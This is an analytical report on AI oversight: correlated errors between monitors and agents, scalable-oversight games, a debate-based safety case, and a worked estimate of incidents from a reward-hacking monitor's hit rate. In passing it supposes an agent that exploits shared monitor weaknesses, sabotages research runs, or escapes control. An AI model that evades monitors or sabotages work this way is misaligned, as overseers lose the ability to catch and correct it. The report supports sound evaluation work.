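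Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared models from different developers, so that shared training wouldn't explain the result. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The effect was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of it. These models are now old, and the tests were multiple-choice, so the size of the effect in today's monitors is unknown.

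Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges are more likely to accept answers from models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from other models as correct or incorrect without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Similarity still correlated with a judge's approval after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65). A monitor that resembles the agent it watches could therefore be more likely to accept the agent's mistakes.

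CAPA usually can't serve as ρ in the formula for joint misses. It equals the correlation between two models' errors if there are only two possible verdicts, the models give definite answers, and both have the same error rate. Even then, it covers errors on all cases, while the formula needs the correlation between misses on bad ones. It is simpler to run both monitors on the same bad transcripts and count how many both miss. An agent that knows the monitors' weaknesses might choose actions that both miss, in which case the second monitor adds nothing.

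### Comparisons at equal Elo gaps

Engels and colleagues are unusual in trying to turn oversight test results into an overall probability of failure. They measured models' general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. For each game, they fitted lines relating general ability to skill as the overseer and as the opponent. This lets them compare the four games at the same gap in general ability between overseer and opponent, which most comparisons between protocols don't do.

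The reported success rates, from 51.7% for debate to 9.4% for the wargame, are estimates for a gap of 400 points. The models tested had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so the estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data.

The games also differ in how often a player would win by guessing. Engels and colleagues note that a random debate judge wins half the time. They also write that random players almost never win the other games, but the rules of two of those games contradict this. In Mafia, if each day's vote eliminated a random player, the villagers would win 38% of games if the first vote came before the first killing, and 47% if it came after. Both figures are far above the estimated 13.5%. In the backdoor game, the inspector only sees code that contains a working backdoor, so an inspector that called everything corrupt would win every time. Researchers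 would need to include clean programs to penalize that strategy. For the wargame, they could measure the baseline by running it with a monitor that takes no useful action.

An equal Elo gap makes the opponents comparable, but not the success rates, because the chance baselines differ. Debate's 51.7% is just above chance, while the villagers' 13.5% is below what they would get by choosing at random.

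Engels and colleagues estimate the success rate of oversight through a chain of increasingly capable models by multiplying the success rates of the steps. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time give an overall rate of 73%. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another. Positive correlation would raise the overall rate, because every step has to succeed, and perfectly correlated steps would all succeed together 90% of the time. With layered monitors, positive correlation lowers the overall rate, because only one monitor has to succeed.

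They propose that, with more realistic games, such a failure rate could estimate the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. Failures in current games are too different from a loss of control to support that estimate. In debate, for example, the judge fails by accepting a wrong answer to a quiz question, and we would need further evidence of how often wrong verdicts lead to harm.

### What a safety case needs from a debate judge

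A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data center, and the developer trains it through debate, both before and during deployment. The argument has four parts:

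1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers except in a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, during deployment.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Judge accuracy supports the second part of the argument, but the usual percentage doesn't separate systematic errors from random ones. Buhl and colleagues argue that judges' random errors should average out over training, so they need a limit only on systematic errors, such as those caused by human biases. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time. The first has an 80% chance of being right on any question, so honesty earns more reward on every question. The second is always right on four-fifths of questions and always wrong on the rest, so training would teach the agent to give false answers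 to a fifth of them.

The difference matters again when the agent submits its finished research paper. In the proposed safeguard, the developer uses the paper only if it passes every one of several debates. With five debates, the first judge would let a false paper through 0.2⁵ = 0.03% of the time, while the second would pass the same false papers in all five.

Experimenters would need several verdicts on each question to tell these judges apart. Judges in the human debates of Michael and colleagues were 84% accurate, and their errors could be of either kind or a mixture. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in fields with known answers, such as mathematics, but accept that the results might not carry over to questions that nobody can check. They don't know how low the systematic error has to be. Their sketch uses an AI simulation of human judges during training, so the simulation's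 systematic errors need a limit too.

The fourth part turns the error rate into a risk. Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotaging the research would take at least Z bad actions within one run, and that every error does as much damage as possible. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 1% and Z is 30. The agent then makes 10 errors per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is below one in a million. If the agent behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth, its average error rate is still 1%, but it sabotages one run in 100. The argument therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run, not just on the average error rate.

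Buhl and colleagues restrict the argument to settings where a few mistakes can't do great harm, and they don't think current techniques can support a strong version of it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases have moved away from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Measured judge accuracy would be only a small part of such a case.

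### From the test to deployment

All these calculations assume that error rates measured in a test hold in real use. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on the choice of test cases. The lower figure is the one given in a news report by 葉 (2026), *AI安全監控評測現盲點 漏報率落差達百倍恐釀防禦假象*.

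Error rates can also go out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release model tests, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A hit rate measured on one model may therefore overstate the hit rate on its successor.

Another approach is to control the failure rate during deployment instead of predicting it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several weak overseers score each action that an agent proposes. The system penalizes actions whose scores differ from those of a safe default, such as doing nothing. The penalty increases after each violation and decreases slightly after each safe action. They prove that the long-run violation rate stays at or below a chosen target, even if situations change or an adversary chooses them. In tests on coding tasks and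 text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets.

The guarantee depends on finding out after each action whether it was a violation. If sabotage goes unnoticed, the system counts it as a safe action and becomes less cautious. The guarantee also covers only an average, so it is little help where a single violation could be a disaster.

### A worked chain

METR's best monitor caught 87% of reward hacking, with false alarms on 5% of good transcripts. Suppose a company runs this monitor on 100,000 transcripts a month and it flags 6.6% of those it checks. The table gives a range for the number of serious incidents. The hit rates of 93% and 87% are based on METR's result and its margin of error, while 60% allows for the monitor catching less in real use. The false-alarm rates cover the uncertainty from a test with about 1,000 good transcripts. The coverage, response and harm figures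 are invented.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 6.4% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Hit rate | 93% | 87% | 60% |
| Prevalence, by the Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.23% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Bad transcripts a month | 231 | 1,951 | 5,319 |
| Coverage | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Response rate | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Share of bad transcripts not stopped | 8% | 21% | 51% |
| Bad transcripts not stopped | 18 | 419 | 2,734 |
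| Chance that one causes a serious incident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Serious incidents a month | 0.002 | 0.14 | 2.7 |

The published 87% is compatible with anything from one serious incident in 45 years to almost three a month. The low end uses every favorable assumption and the high end every unfavorable one, so the true rate probably lies well inside the range. A low hit rate raises the estimate for two reasons. More bad transcripts get through, and the same number of flags implies that there were more bad transcripts to begin with.

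Prevalence contributes the most to the spread, with a factor of 23 between the low and high estimates. The chance of a serious incident contributes a factor of 10, and the share not stopped a factor of 6.5. The company could narrow the prevalence estimate by having people read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts. If they found 20 bad ones, prevalence would be between about 1.3% and 3.1%, provided they can recognize bad behavior. The overall range would then shrink from a factor of about 1,500 to about 150.

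If the company added a second monitor with the same 13% miss rate, both monitors would miss 1.7% of bad transcripts if their errors were independent, but 7.3% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The company can't tell which applies without testing both monitors on the same bad transcripts.

Outsiders could check such an estimate only if the company published these figures:

- the hit rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, with the numbers of bad and good cases behind them, and whether the threshold was set on separate cases
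- the hit rate for each kind and severity of bad behavior, and for each method of producing test cases
- the share of transcripts flagged in real use, and the results of checking a random sample by hand, including transcripts the monitor passed
- coverage, separately for good and bad test cases, and what happens to transcripts that the monitor doesn't read
- the share of correct flags that reviewers recognize, and how long they take to act
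- the number of bad test cases that all layers missed
- for debate and consultancy, several judges' verdicts on each question, so that readers can separate random errors from systematic ones
- the assumed harm from each kind of unstopped case, with a range and the reasons for it
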